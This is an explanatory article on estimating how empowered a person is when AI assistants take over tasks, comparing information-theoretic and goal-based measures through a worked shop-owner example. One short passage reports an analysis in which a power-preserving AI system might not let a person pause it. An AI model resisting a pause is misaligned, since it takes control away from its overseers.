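# Counting unused skills when estimating how empowered a person is

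## What is being estimated, and why unused skills are a problem

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, empowerment is how far a person can bring about different outcomes through their own choices. Researchers who want AI systems to preserve or increase empowerment need to estimate it for each person, which depends on knowing what that person is able to do. An observer learns about abilities mostly by seeing them used, and so learns little about whether a person could do the tasks they hand over. AI assistants have made it easy to hand tasks over.

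Three years ago, the owner of a small shop could reliably do four office jobs: write to suppliers, keep the accounts, prepare the tax return and repair the shop's website. An AI assistant now does the last three, and she still writes the letters. Suppose that if she tried each job today without the assistant, her true chances of success would be 1 for the letters, 0.8 for the accounts, 0.6 for the tax return and 0.2 for the website. Someone estimating how empowered she is doesn't know these numbers and has only a recent record of her doing one job, and perhaps an old record of her doing all four.

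### Influence, counted in bits

The usual starting point is information theory, the mathematics of communication channels, which measures uncertainty as entropy. Suppose the owner has time for one job each afternoon, and a visitor who arrives in the evening does not know which of the four jobs she did. If all four are equally likely, the visitor can find out with two yes-or-no questions, so the entropy is two bits. In general, the entropy of an outcome S is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log2 p(s), where p(s) is the probability of each possible outcome s. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain.

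Mutual information is the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let A be the job she chooses and S the state of the shop in the evening. Then

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

which is the uncertainty about the evening minus whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows her choice. Go back for a moment to the time when she was reliable at everything, and let her pick each job equally often. Knowing her choice then removes all doubt about the evening, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits.

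Now change her habits and leave her abilities alone. If she writes letters on 85 afternoons in a hundred and does each other job on five, the mutual information drops to about 0.85 bits. If she writes letters every afternoon it is zero, because her choices no longer vary and the evening has nothing to reflect. She has lost no skill at all. (Mutual information under a person's actual behaviour does have its uses, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes it an objective for assistants under the name effective empowerment.)

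To get rid of this dependence on habit, the classic definition takes a maximum. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and what its sensors later register:

capacity = the maximum of I(A;S) over every way of choosing A.

Work on assisting people often uses states of the world instead of sensor readings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when every action has one certain result, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes she can reach. Four jobs with four different results give log2 4 = 2 bits, even if she rarely does three of them. Two ways of getting the same result count once, so typing a letter and writing it by hand count as one outcome if they lead to the same state of the world that evening.

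Taking the maximum solves only half of the problem of unused skills. It no longer matters how often the owner chooses each job, but the calculation still needs the probabilities of what would follow if she chose it, even for jobs she never does. Salge and colleagues point out that observed frequencies are not enough to supply these probabilities, and that one has to intervene by setting the action and observing the result. A log in which the owner never opens the website's code contains no information of that kind about the website.

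A second difficulty arises when success is uncertain. Given her true chances of success today, and assuming that a failed attempt leaves the shop as it was, the capacity is about 1.55 bits. To reach this maximum, she would have to attempt the website on more than one afternoon in five, even though four out of five of those attempts would fail. The attempts are this frequent because a repaired website is very informative about what she chose. This is coherent as a measure of influence, but it is an odd account of what she can get done.

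### From influence to attaining goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) bases its measure of empowerment on goals. A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the evenings when the accounts balance. Goal-attainment capability, written C, is essentially the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it.

Their formula works backwards from the goal. C is 1 in any state where the goal already holds and 0 in a final state where it does not. In every other state, C is the expected C of the next state multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1, so a goal that is sure to be reached scores less the further away it is. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also allows a factor of exactly 1, since a period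 of fixed length needs no discount. C is then the probability of success. This version is more convenient for studying unused skills, because a discount would lower C for slowness as well as for inability. Without the discount, the owner's four values of C are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

Because of the condition "if they pursued it", C for the tax return depends on what would happen if she tried to prepare it, whether or not she wants to. An AI system that computes C therefore needs a goal-conditioned policy, which is a model of how a person would act for each goal they might hold, including goals they do not hold now. Heitzig and Potham take this model as given, and warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour could lead to wishful thinking. For someone who has delegated most of her work, this model contains nearly everything that is hard to find out.

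To get from single goals to a person's overall power, they add up over goals and take a logarithm:

I = log2 Σ C^ζ.

This I is individual power, which differs from the mutual information I(A;S), though both are measured in bits. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log2 k bits of individual power, so both approaches give 2 bits for four reliable skills.

The form of the expression follows from a list of axioms. All goals count equally. Adding a goal that is out of reach changes nothing. Power in two unconnected spheres of life adds up, which is why the expression has a logarithm. Reliability is worth having for its own sake, which forces the exponent ζ (zeta) above 1. For example, with ζ = 1, two goals that a person can attain for certain score 1 bit, and so do four goals that each depend on a coin toss. With ζ = 2, each coin-toss goal contributes a quarter, so the four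 sum to 1 and score 0 bits, while the two certain goals still score 1 bit.

The axioms leave open how far above 1 the exponent ζ should be. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. A person who can bring about any one of four outcomes at will has 2 bits. If chance determines the outcome whatever she does, each C is 1/4, the squares sum to 1/4, and the result is −2 bits. They treat the second case as the mirror image of the first, and only ζ = 2 puts the two equally far from zero. This makes ζ = 2 a reasonable convention, but it hardly proves that the value is correct. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ = 1, which would give the shop owner log2 2.6, or 1.38 bits. The calculations below use ζ = 2.

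| Job | Who does it now | True chance alone (C) | C² | Credit from the old record | Credit from the recent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Owner | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts | Assistant | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax return | Assistant | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Website | Assistant | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 2.04 | 4 | 1 |
| Individual power | | | 1.03 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

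Crediting all four skills in full gives 2 bits. Crediting only the skill in use gives 0, the score of someone who has no choice because only one outcome is open to her. The true values give log2 2.04, or about 1.03 bits, so the first rule is 0.97 bits too high and the second is 1.03 bits too low.

The midpoint of the two simple rules' estimates, 1 bit, is close to the true value here only by coincidence. If the three delegated skills had all stayed at 0.95, the true value would be about 1.89 bits, and if they had all fallen to 0.2, it would be 0.16 bits. Neither rule uses any information about the current state of the delegated skills, so in both cases they would still give 2 bits and 0 bits, and the midpoint would still be 1 bit.

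The size of the error depends on which skill the estimator gets wrong. Leaving out the website barely matters, lowering the figure from 1.03 bits to 1.00, but crediting it in full raises the figure to log2 3, or 1.58. For the accounts, omission is the more serious error, because it lowers the figure to 0.49 bits. An estimator with little time should first look for skills that are probably still good but missing from the record, and for any counted in full that are probably gone.

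### Four kinds of capability

People who disagree about what the shop owner "can do" may simply have different things in mind, and four terms keep these apart.

Her demonstrated capability is what an observer has seen her do in the period under study. That is the letters if the period is the past month and all four jobs if it is the past four years, so the term means little unless the period is specified.

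Her latent capability is what she could do if she tried, whether or not anyone has seen her do it. It includes the four chances in the table. It also includes things she has never attempted, such as negotiating a lease, if she would succeed at them.

Retained capability is narrower, covering only the part of a previously demonstrated skill that a person still has. We measure it as the chance that an attempt succeeds under stated conditions. For the accounts, that chance is 0.8 when she has one afternoon, her usual software and no assistant. It might differ on another afternoon or with different software.

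Recoverable capability is skill that a person lacks today but would regain with a stated amount of practice. Suppose a weekend with her old notes would raise her chance of succeeding with the website from 0.2 to 0.9. Her power would then rise from 1.03 bits to about 1.49. Her current power is still 1.03, but a report that gives only that figure would mislead, because she could reach 1.49 in a weekend.

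Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives a reason for distinguishing the last two. An organisation can reassign a task from an AI system to a person at once, but this does not immediately restore the skill the task requires. He also separates people's capabilities from their reliance on AI and from the allocation of tasks. These three are usually hard to distinguish in a log of completed work. The assistant may be doing the owner's accounts because she cannot do them, because she would rather not, or because someone set the software up that way.

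Heydari notes that taking the AI away and watching what a person can do shows their current capability, but not what they could have done had they never used it. If the owner scores 0.6 on the tax return without the assistant, the estimate should use that score. But the score doesn't show that the assistant caused the 0.4 shortfall, because had she never used one, she might have hired an accountant.

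### Why an AI system would need the estimate

Estimates of empowerment can be used to help people without guessing what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *AvE*, using a simulated grid where heavy blocks hem in a person trying to reach a square, and an assistant can move the blocks. One version of the assistant inferred the person's destination from their movements. When the person was boxed in at the centre, this version succeeded every time if it had two candidate squares, including the right one. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the right square was missing from the candidates, and to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had typically pushed a block onto the true destination, leaving the person beside it with no move that could correct the mistake.

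A second version's only objective was to increase the number of different states that could follow from the person's moves. It succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for goal inference in the favourable case. Its calculation assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring square, which is harmless in a grid world. The equivalent assumption in the shop is that the owner can still do her accounts, which may be false.

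The same gap appears with language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes assistants that learn to fill in the predictable parts of a text and leave the consequential choices to the writer. Doing this exactly would require the writer's true policy, which the developers don't have, so they use a pre-trained language model instead. That model has little information about which tasks a particular person has fallen out of practice at.

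The other use is noticing when people are losing power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want a measure that can track this loss because human control may erode through many transfers that each look unremarkable. The shop owner made three such transfers. A monitor that counted only skills in use would have shown her falling from 2 bits to 1.58, then 1, then 0 on the days she delegated, before any skill had time to fade. A monitor that relied on the old record would show 2 bits indefinitely.

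An estimate would also help an AI system decide which tasks to hand back to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that such systems accept small inefficiencies and deliberately give people some tasks, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the results of what they delegate. Choosing those tasks requires some idea of which skills are slipping. A falling estimate does not necessarily mean harm, however. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts losing a skill as disempowering only when the person needed it to perceive their situation accurately, recognise what they value or act on those values.

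### The order of the work

1. List the outcomes that matter and state the conditions of an attempt, including tools, helpers, time and notice. The list affects the result directly: splitting the website job into two goals would change the total in bits.
2. Choose a measure, and check what it does with a skill that never appears in the data.
3. Look for the reasons behind each gap in the record before treating any gap as inability.
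4. Date the last good evidence for each unused skill and allow for what may have faded since.
5. Test the skills on which the answer most depends, where a test is safe and the person agrees to it.
6. Estimate the remaining skills from whatever attempts the data do contain, and give each one a range.
7. Work out what an assistant would do if the estimate were too high, and what it would do if it were too low, before letting it act on the number.

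## Deciding which unused skills to credit

Anyone estimating how empowered the shop owner is must first decide whether and how to count a skill she never uses. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually while discussing power, welfare or free will. Most of their positions amount to one of three rules. Under the exercise rule, people get credit only for what they do. Under the unlimited rule, they get credit for whatever they could do. Under the stated-conditions rule, they get credit for what they could do with specified help and within a specified time.

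Three cases show the differences. Two people have not eaten for three days. One is fasting, and the other has no food. A woman who spoke fluent Portuguese when she lived in Lisbon has not used it for ten years. The council would cancel a man's parking fine if he sent in a one-page form, but he has never heard of the form.

### Crediting only what people exercise

The best defence of the exercise rule comes from the study of political power. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that one person has power over another insofar as they can get the other to do something the other would not have done anyway. He measured the amount as

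M = p1 − p2,

where p1 is the probability of the response if the first person acts and p2 is its probability if they do not. In his example, a student has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

This would be true even if Dahl never made the threat. Critics nevertheless accuse his school of the exercise fallacy, the mistake of equating power with its exercise. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a policeman at a junction has the power to direct traffic before he raises his hand. The criticism applies more to the school's research methods than to Dahl's definition. He admitted that the definition depends on observations that researchers often cannot make. When he and his colleagues studied New Haven, they looked at whose preferences prevailed in actual decisions.

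One good reason to credit only the skills a person has been seen to use is that it avoids claims almost nothing could disprove. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Robert Dahl complained that people who believe in a hidden ruling group can make this kind of claim. If the supposed rulers lose a vote, the believer can always reply that they did not care about that one. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl's school, quotes his demand that such theorists examine "an array of specific cases". The same objection applies to a claim about skills such as "She could do the accounts if she really had to", because a defender can explain away each failure by saying that she did not really have to.

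The exercise rule is also the right one for some purposes. A doctor checking on a two-year-old wants to know whether the child eats, and has little interest in whether the child has the option.

However, it does badly on the cases above. The person who fasts and the person who starves both score 0 for being nourished, though only the person fasting could choose to eat. The Portuguese speaker scores 0 if the record covers the past year and 1 if it goes back eleven years. The man with the fine scores 0, which seems right, but he would also score 0 if he knew all about the form and preferred to pay.

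### Crediting whatever people could do

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) offers a way to tell fasting from starving. In his terms, a person's functionings are the things they manage to do or be, such as being well nourished, and their capability is the range of functionings they could achieve. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving have the same functioning with respect to food but very different capabilities, because only the first could choose to eat.

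The argument for crediting unused options is that having an option is worth something even to a person who turns it down. The shop owner chose to hand her accounts to an assistant, just as the man who fasts chose not to eat. Counting the accounts against her for that reason alone would treat her choice as a loss. The unlimited rule is also better for people who have never had a chance to show what they can do, because their past behaviour mostly reflects the opportunities they had.

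The problem is that "could" is ambiguous. The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes ability, which is what a person can do when conditions are suitable, from ableness, which is what they can do in their actual conditions. The starving woman has the ability to eat but not the ableness, because there is no food in the house. If "could" refers to ability, the unlimited rule gives her full credit for being able to feed herself, which puts her level with the fasting man, as the exercise rule did. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that Sen's capabilities are a form of individual power, and that anyone measuring them needs Morriss's distinction.

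If the rule sets no time limit for learning, the Portuguese speaker gets full credit, since she could relearn whatever she has lost. But her neighbour, who has never spoken Portuguese, also gets credit because he or she could learn it in a few years with a good teacher, and the same reasoning would credit almost everyone with almost any skill.

In the parking fine example, "he could do it if he tried" is ambiguous. The man would succeed if he tried sending in the form, but if he tried to get the fine cancelled, he would fail, because he would write the council an angry letter and then pay. Philosophers have run into the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses one proposal, that a person can do something if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. The entry notes that this proposal does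 not explain what makes an action practically available. Someone must still decide whether sending in the form is available to a man who has never heard of it.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses a measure that counts the goals a person can freely choose to reach "given their information, cognitive capabilities, and others' behavior". The man therefore gets little credit for being able to cancel his fine until somebody tells him about the form. This seems right for an estimate of his present power, since he cannot choose an outcome by a route he does not know exists. Telling him about the form also raises his score. Under the unlimited rule, he would already have full credit, so an assistant would gain nothing by mentioning it.

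Knowing the options is not always enough either, as people make mistakes when they choose. Heitzig and Potham analyse a system that decides how many options to offer someone, when each option leads to a different outcome. The person picks the option they need more often than any other, but not always. How much more often depends on a number β (beta): the right option is e^β times as likely as each wrong one. If there are k options, the chance of getting the intended outcome is

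C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

With β = 2, the right option is about 7.4 times as likely as each wrong one. Six options then give C = 0.60 for each outcome and 1.09 bits of individual power. Twenty options lower C to 0.28 and individual power to 0.65 bits. Someone who counted every reachable outcome in full would report 2.58 bits for six options and 4.32 for twenty, and would conclude that twenty were better. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or roughly six in this example.

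### Crediting what people could do under stated conditions

Philosophers of ability draw a distinction close to Morriss's, between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet. She has the specific ability to serve because she has everything she needs. If she were miles from a court without a racquet, she would still have the general ability but not the specific one.

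Either notion can mislead an estimator. Specific ability depends on accidents, so the shop owner lacks the specific ability to do her accounts whenever her laptop battery is flat. People tend to keep crediting a general ability after the facts that justified it have changed, as when they still describe the woman who lived in Lisbon as a Portuguese speaker. On one view in the encyclopedia, having a general ability means having the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. An estimator can therefore write down the range, as with the shop owner's 0.8 for the accounts, which assumes one afternoon, her usual software and no assistant.

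Such a figure describes attempts nobody has seen, but watching the person make repeated attempts could show it to be false. This answers most of Dahl's objection to unexercised power, which was aimed at claims that no observation could disprove. Dahl held that any statement of how much power a person has must also specify the means they use and the responses in question. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes a later definition by Keith Dowding that explicitly covers unexercised power. Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across possible situations that differ from the real one only in certain preferences.

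Given the food they actually have and a day to eat it, the fasting man now scores 1 and the starving woman scores 0. The man who was fined scores close to 0 if nobody tells him about the form and close to 1 if somebody does.

What a person is able to do need not depend on who is asking. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jane, who can ride a bike but has just had hers stolen. Whether it is true to say that she can ride her bike may depend on whether the conversation is about her skill or her journey home, and some philosophers doubt that what she is able to do could vary with other people's interests. However, the speaker's interests only determine which facts about Jane are relevant. Her chance of riding home with a bike and her chance without one are both facts about her, and they stay the same whatever the conversation is about.

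In practice, people may pick conditions that give the answer they want. For example, a company that sells an assistant could always measure its customers' abilities with the assistant switched on. The best protection is to fix the conditions before measuring, and to report any score that includes the assistant's help next to one that does not.

### The conditions, applied to one speaker

The figures below, invented for illustration, show how much the details matter in the Portuguese speaker's case. The outcome to be scored is that she telephones a plumber in Lisbon, explains that a pipe is leaking and agrees on a date for the repair. Each row changes one thing about the base case, in which she rings straight away, without help.

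| Condition | Chance credited (C) | C² |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: no help, notice or practice | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| With a translation app | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| With a bilingual friend on the line | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| With a day's notice | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After two weeks of daily practice | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Success only requires that the plumber understands there is a leak | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Credit only for chances of 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 |
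| Calls she is too nervous to make count as failures | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Every row describes the same woman on the same day. An estimator who reports that her Portuguese is "still usable" or "gone" has picked one of these rows without saying so.

Stating an outcome, as the table does, also separates skills that people often treat as one. The encyclopedia describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but still knows how to ski and can teach it. He scores 0 for reaching the bottom himself but might score quite well for getting a pupil there. Similarly, the shop owner may be unable to prepare a tax return but good at finding mistakes in one.

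People do almost everything with tools, so a test of the shop owner's "unaided" ability shouldn't take away her computer. A sensible base case might allow the tools she normally has and exclude any person or system that would do the job for her. The translation app is a borderline case. If she uses it to look up the word for "pipe", it works as a dictionary, but if it speaks to the plumber for her, it is closer to an interpreter.

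AI assistants make this choice urgent. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the chance of reaching a goal depends on what the AI system does as well as on what the person does. If the assistant would prepare her tax return, her C for a finished return is close to 1, even if she can no longer prepare one herself. To account for such dependence, they suggest making the system assume that, at some small rate, it will turn into an agent that acts at random or even tries to reduce people's power.

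Suppose, for simplicity, that the assistant is perfect when running, has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable on a given afternoon, and does nothing when unavailable. The owner's C is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96 for the website and 0.99 for the accounts. Her skills at the two tasks are very different, but her scores for a single afternoon are nearly the same. A calculation over a longer period, in which failures last, would give her own skills more weight. But anyone who wants to know about those skills should also compute the scores with the assistant switched off.

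Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a pause button depends on knowing how much power a person has both with and without the system's help. Their system would usually let the person pause it, but might not if the person had much more power with its help.

Money raises a similar problem, since the shop owner could pay an accountant. Morriss uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for equating power with the resources behind it. Dowding replies that this is not a fallacy if one measures resources relative to what other people have. His point matters for any kind of help that many people might need at once. The shop owner can normally hire an accountant within a week, but if an outage stopped every small business's assistant in the last week of the tax year, the same money might not get her one.

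**Notice.** A day's notice raises the speaker's chance from 0.35 to 0.50, because she can look up the vocabulary and rehearse her opening sentences. Whether to assume notice depends on how the need would arise. She would have a day to prepare if a tap were dripping, but not if a pipe had burst. For skills that matter in emergencies, the figure without notice is the important one, even if most uses are planned.

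The rise from 0.35 to 0.85 with two weeks' practice is the difference between her retained and her recoverable capability. A goal-based measure can unintentionally blur this difference. If the goal is to get a repair date agreed by tonight, her C is 0.35. If the deadline is two weeks away, and the model of her behaviour includes practising in the meantime, her C is 0.85. Whether relearning counts then depends on the deadline, which may have been set for an unrelated reason. An estimator should therefore state the amount of practice allowed as a separate figure, based on evidence of how quickly such skills come back.

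Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that a single attempt is weak evidence of whether someone has an ability. A good golfer can miss an easy putt that she is able to make, and a hopeless darts player can hit the bull once in his life without having the ability to hit it. The philosopher Romy Jaster's account of ability, also described in the encyclopedia, requires a person to succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to act.

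The estimator has to decide what counts as "sufficiently high". If only chances of 0.8 or more earn credit, the speaker gets none today and would still get none if practice had raised her chance to 0.75. Using C itself avoids this all-or-nothing result. A cut-off makes more sense where a failed attempt does harm, as with repairing a gas boiler.

How someone interprets "relevant" can change the figure just as much. Her 0.35 might be an average of 0.6 with patient plumbers on a clear line and 0.1 with hurried ones on a building site, in equal numbers. Someone who tests her only with patient plumbers will report 0.6. The encyclopedia would call an ability that works only in such favourable conditions a local one.

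Some successes don't depend on skill. The philosopher Anthony Kenny observed that he could pick out a card that was either red or black on request, but not a red one, even though half of his attempts would produce a red card. Under Dahl's subtraction, M is 0 because the chance of a red card is 0.5 whether or not Kenny is trying for one. If one plumber in ten would have rung back and arranged a date anyway, the speaker's contribution is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.

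However, the subtraction hides the owner's skill when an assistant is running. If the assistant will balance the shop's accounts whether or not she tries, p1 and p2 are both close to 1, so M is close to 0 no matter how good she is. For unused skills, p2 should be estimated for the case where she does not try and the assistant is off.

**Unwillingness and fear.** The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He cannot bring himself to choose one, so most people would say he is unable to take one, even though "he would do it if he tried" is true of him. The man who is fasting is different because nothing prevents him from changing his mind, and if he did, he would eat.

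This suggests a practical test of whether the obstacle would still be there if the person came to want the outcome. If it would not, the person is merely unwilling, and the estimate should ignore the obstacle. An obstacle that would remain limits what they can do, much as a missing tool does. For example, the speaker is embarrassed by her rusty Portuguese, and on four of every ten occasions when she decides to ring the plumber, she hangs up before anyone answers. Her chance of getting a date from the plumber is then 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21.

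Recording the 0.6 and the 0.35 separately is better than reporting only their product, because different changes would help with each. Practice might raise the 0.35 without calming her nerves, while her nerves would not hold her back with a plumber who answers text messages. The same separation would be useful for a man who knows about the parking form but is convinced that he would fill it in wrongly. He may be very unlikely to send a form that would very probably succeed.

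### Disagreements about values and about evidence

Suppose two estimators had watched the speaker make a thousand calls under every condition in the table. They would agree on all the figures, but one might still want to report 0.35 because a person should be able to manage without a commercial app, and the other 0.60 because the speaker always has her phone with her. This disagreement is about values, so more calls would not resolve it. Each estimator should state the choice openly so that others can reject it.

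Whether to credit options that people decline is a matter of value. Nobody disputes what the fasting man and the starving woman have eaten, and Sen's distinction matters to those who think that having the choice is valuable in itself. How much relearning to allow, what standard the call must meet, whether a fear should count against someone and how to weigh one outcome against another are also largely matters of value. Dahl asked whether he had more power over ten students than the New Haven police had over the drivers outside his office. He could bring the students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the police could stop about half the drivers from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question had no answer unless one was prepared to treat the two as comparable. Heitzig and Potham treat a person's goals as comparable by counting them all equally, and the data could not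 show that they are right.

The figures are questions of evidence, and so are whether two weeks of practice would be enough, how often the app mistranslates, and whether the woman puts the phone down out of fear or because she has thought of something better to do. Much of the disagreement between Dahl's school and its critics is also about evidence. Both sides can accept that the policeman has power before he raises his hand and still disagree about how much a researcher may claim without having seen him raise it.

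The two kinds of disagreement are easiest to confuse when evidence is missing. If nobody has retested a skill, an estimator who enters 0 in the table has in effect decided that crediting a lost skill is worse than overlooking one that survives. An estimator who enters the ten-year-old score has in effect decided the opposite. Either number will look like a measurement to later readers. The estimator can avoid this by entering a range and noting that nobody has retested the skill.

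## What existing measures credit

Every published measure of empowerment has a rule, stated or implied, for counting unused skills. The rule depends on whether the measure gets its probabilities from a model of everything a person could physically do, a record of what the person did, or a model of how the person would pursue each goal. For the same shop owner on the same day, the results can range from 0 to 2 bits.

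### Channel capacity

Channel capacity is a maximum over every way a person might choose their actions. Du and colleagues point out that the action probabilities that give this maximum are used only in the calculation and never generate behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise treat them as a way to score a situation, and warn against reading them as a prediction of what the person will do.

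As a result, capacity can credit people with skills they never had, depending on what counts as an action. If "attempt the website" is one action, the owner's skill enters the calculation as her 0.2 chance of success, and her capacity is about 1.55 bits. But if the actions are keystrokes, some sequence of them repairs the website, and the repair gets full credit because the maximum covers all sequences. The same is true of the other three jobs, so her capacity is at least 2 bits. A visitor who had never seen code would score the same at the same keyboard, because the calculation ignores whether a person could find the right sequence. Heitzig and Potham criticise capacity for leaving out bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to choose well.

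Estimated capacity can also be too low. An estimator who takes the possible actions from the owner's recent log will list only letter-writing. Capacity is zero when only one action is listed, and maximizing over the list doesn't account for actions missing from it.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to compute capacity. It starts with a guess at how often the person takes each action and calculates how likely each later state is. It then shifts weight towards the actions whose results stand out most, and repeats both steps until the mutual information stops rising. Du and colleagues note that this becomes impractical with many states, many actions or a long time horizon. Modelling an hour at a keyboard involves all three. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, this is why researchers turned to substitutes.

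### The spread of random rollouts

Du and colleagues wanted to train an assistant while real people were using it, so they needed a score that a computer could produce quickly. Their substitute simulates many sequences of random actions, called rollouts, each starting from the present state and lasting a fixed number of steps. It uses the variance of the final states as its estimate of empowerment, with higher variance meaning higher empowerment.

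The researchers tested the variance-based score in the grid world with heavy blocks, where they could also count distinct final states directly over 1,000 simulated runs. When blocks trapped the person in a corner, the assistant that used the direct count always got them to their destination, in 5.24 steps on average. The assistant that used the variance succeeded 99 per cent of the time and took 8.79 steps on average. The researchers explain that the inaccurate score occasionally led the assistant to block the destination.

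One source of inaccuracy is that variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose one person can end up at either −10 or +10 on a line, and another at any whole number from 1 to 10. If all the outcomes are equally likely, the first person's variance is 100 and the second's is 8.25, but the first person's capacity is 1 bit and the second's is 3.3 bits. Variance also includes spread caused by chance, so Du and colleagues have to assume that random disturbances are small and about the same size everywhere.

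The owner's habits don't affect this score, so delegating doesn't lower it. However, the score depends on what random actions can achieve. Suppose repairing the website takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A random run would succeed about once in a million tries, so 1,000 runs would almost certainly all fail. Easy moves, such as stepping into a free square, soon turn up in random runs. The score therefore credits everyone with easy moves, including people who can't make them, and gives almost no credit for anything that takes skill.

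### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour. In slightly simplified notation, its formula is

effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γ^t I(A_t; S⁺ | S_t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

S_t and A_t are the state and the person's action at time t, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, sets how far ahead S⁺ tends to be and how much weight later decisions get. The expected value is an average over the situations that arise when the person and the assistant behave as they actually do. Each term measures how much an observer would learn about the future by seeing what the person does now.

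The paper gives two main reasons for this choice. First, developers can in practice only collect samples of what people do, and have none from a more capable version of the same person. Second, the assistant should help people reach the states they want and need not help with all the others. If the owner has no interest in negotiating leases, her assistant shouldn't spend effort keeping that option open.

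The second reason is a good one for choosing an assistant's objective but a poor one for estimating a person's ability, because a log of her behaviour doesn't show whether she has delegated an unused skill or has no use for it.

The owner's four jobs show how large the effect is. The figures below cover her choice on a single afternoon, so the discount does not apply. The middle column assumes she is reliable at all four jobs. The right-hand column uses her true chances of success today (1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2) and assumes that a failed attempt leaves the shop as it was.

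| How she divides her afternoons | All four skills reliable | Today's skills |
|---|---|---|
| Each job equally often | 2.00 bits | 1.52 bits |
| Letters on 90 per cent, the rest shared equally | 0.63 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Letters every afternoon | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The drop down the middle column comes entirely from habit. Comparing the two columns shows that a real loss of skill lowers the score by 0.48 bits if she still does every job equally often, by about 0.06 bits if she mostly writes letters, and not at all if she only writes letters. So the more she delegates, the less we can learn from this measure about whether her skills are fading.

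The paper also proves that effective empowerment is linked to getting what one wants. The proof assumes that the goals people might hold are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable in the long run, and that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Under these assumptions, and given a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the person obtains. A high score therefore implies a high average reward, but a low score is compatible with any average reward. Someone who only ever writes letters doesn't behave as if her goals were spread evenly, and even if the owner met all the assumptions, her score of zero would not show that she was incapable of anything.

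*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* adapts the idea to writing, by treating text that is easy to predict as text over which the writer has little empowerment. The assistant learns to supply the longest continuation for which

−log2 π̂(continuation | text so far) < η,

where π̂ is the probability given by a language model and η is a threshold. With η = 1, the whole continuation must have a probability above one half. If each word is 90 per cent predictable, the limit is six words.

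This rule doesn't estimate whether the person could have written the predictable words herself. A language model might easily predict the standard wording of a letter to the tax office that the owner couldn't write. It might just as easily predict the opening of a letter to a supplier, which she could easily write herself. The rule counts both cases as low empowerment.

### Estimates from the logs of AI agents

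Language-model agents are AI programs that carry out tasks, such as browsing websites, by reading and writing text. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried to measure the effective empowerment of such agents from logs alone.

The simplest method is to count. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s*) is the number of those times that led to state s*, the estimated probability is

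p(s* | s, a) = N(s, a, s*) / N(s, a).

For an action the agent never took, the estimated probability of an outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. This causes no error message because mutual information weights every action by how often it occurs, so an action that never occurs has zero weight and drops out of the sum.

Counting also fails when the same state can be described in different words, because each wording is counted as a new state. Song and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate how much more likely a later state becomes once the action is known. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. When the wording of the descriptions varied, the typical error was 0.438 bits for counting and 0.127 bits for the network. The network handles new wordings of familiar events, but its training examples still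 contain only actions that some agent took.

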